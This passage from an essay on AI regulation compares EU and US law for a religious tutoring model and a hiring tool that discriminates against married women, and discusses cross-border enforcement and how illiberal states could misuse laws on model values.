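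If the news writer falsely reports that a doctor takes bribes, the doctor can sue the party. Unless she is a public figure, she usually has to prove only that the party was careless. The party would have trouble denying that if nobody there had read the story before it was published.

American states can also use consumer law when a seller breaks its promises. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. According to Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*, they accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy" mode that could make sexual images from photographs of real people. The courts haven't yet ruled on these claims. If a company sold the marriage adviser as confidential and then passed Ruth's questions to the elders, the same approach could protect her without requiring the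 state to take a position on marriage.

### A school tutor and a hiring tool

Suppose the owner of a furniture company belongs to the church that built the marriage adviser, and he uses the adviser's model to rank 300 applications for a bookkeeping job. The model puts married women at the bottom. The table compares his hiring tool with the school tutor, assuming the schools are private.

| Use | European Union | United States |
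|---|---|---|
| The tutor teaches that homosexuality is a grave wrong | No specific AI rule; national education law decides | The Constitution largely protects the school and the parents |
| The tutor marks down a gay pupil's maths | A high-risk use under the AI Act from December 2027; national law decides whether it is discrimination | Federal protection is uncertain, especially in a religious school |
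| The hiring tool ranks married women last | Already illegal sex discrimination; also a high-risk use from December 2027 | Illegal sex discrimination if the company has at least 15 employees |

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if people use it to assess what pupils have learned, including to decide what they study next. A tutor that picks the next fractions exercise based on the last one probably qualifies. Its provider will have to check the training data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. The provider must also consider risks to pupils' health and fundamental rights, so a regulator could perhaps ask how the lesson on homosexuality affects gay pupils. But that would stretch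 rules that mainly concern how a system assesses people.

EU equality law doesn't fill the gap. It bans racial discrimination at work and in schools, but bans discrimination based on sexual orientation only at work. EU law would apply if the tutor marked down a pupil for being Roma, but a pupil marked down for being gay would have to rely on national law.

American law gives the pupil even less protection. The main federal ban on sex discrimination in education covers only schools that take federal money, and religious schools can claim an exemption where the ban conflicts with their beliefs. Courts also disagree about whether it protects gay pupils. The federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, so this pupil is just too old.

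The rejected bookkeeper has a much better case. American employers may not reject married women while accepting married men, and the owner can't escape liability by blaming the software. The supplier may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Churches have more freedom to choose their clergy and some other staff, but that freedom doesn't extend to a furniture company.

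The applicant may never learn why nobody called her. But if she sues, her lawyer can ask for access to the tool and submit the same CV 200 times, changing only the sex and marital status. If the married women keep coming last, that is evidence of discrimination, and the lawyer doesn't have to prove what values the model was given. In the EU, such evidence can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

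### Copies in other countries

The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model or system on the EU market, even from outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. But the Act exempts most open-source models from this requirement, so officials may have no representative to contact about the models that would be hardest to withdraw.

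France could search X's office because it was in Paris. A website without staff or money in a country can ignore its orders. In October 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan, which is based in the United States, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay. Even a court judgment may not help, since American courts are reluctant to enforce foreign rulings that would violate the First Amendment.

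A state can still punish residents who use a foreign copy of a model to break its laws. It could also forbid them to possess certain weights. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess an AI model designed to produce sexual images of children. Mill's case for banning a poison with no innocent use would apply to such a model, but not to one tuned to a strict religion.

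### The same powers under an illiberal government

Some governments already regulate the values a model expresses. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Russia extended its ban on "LGBT propaganda" to audiences of all ages in 2022, and its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in 2023. A Russian who ran a counselling chatbot for gay teenagers could face punishment under laws whose stated purpose is to protect children and public order.

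The problem also arises outside dictatorships. In 2021 Hungary restricted minors' access to content that "promotes" homosexuality, and the European Commission took the country to court. The Digital Services Act offers some protection because it treats content that breaks a national law as illegal only if that law complies with EU law. Without that condition, a government could use the Act's reporting system against an assistant that told a gay fourteen-year-old there was nothing wrong with him.

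A law against discriminatory hiring is harder to abuse than a law against discriminatory models. To enforce the hiring law, a government has to identify an applicant and a job, and a court can check whether the employer treated her worse than other applicants. If a law covers a model's values, officials can invoke it whenever they dislike the model's answers. Incitement laws fall somewhere in between. They apply to something a person published, but the Rabat Plan of Action found that states often use vague ones against minorities.

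Public weights are hard to control, which also protects people from governments that want to censor a model's answers. A gay teenager in Moscow with an open-weight model on his own laptop can ask it whether he is ill, and officials can't change the answer. A movement that hates Roma gets the same protection for its model, though the law can still punish it for using the model to threaten someone.
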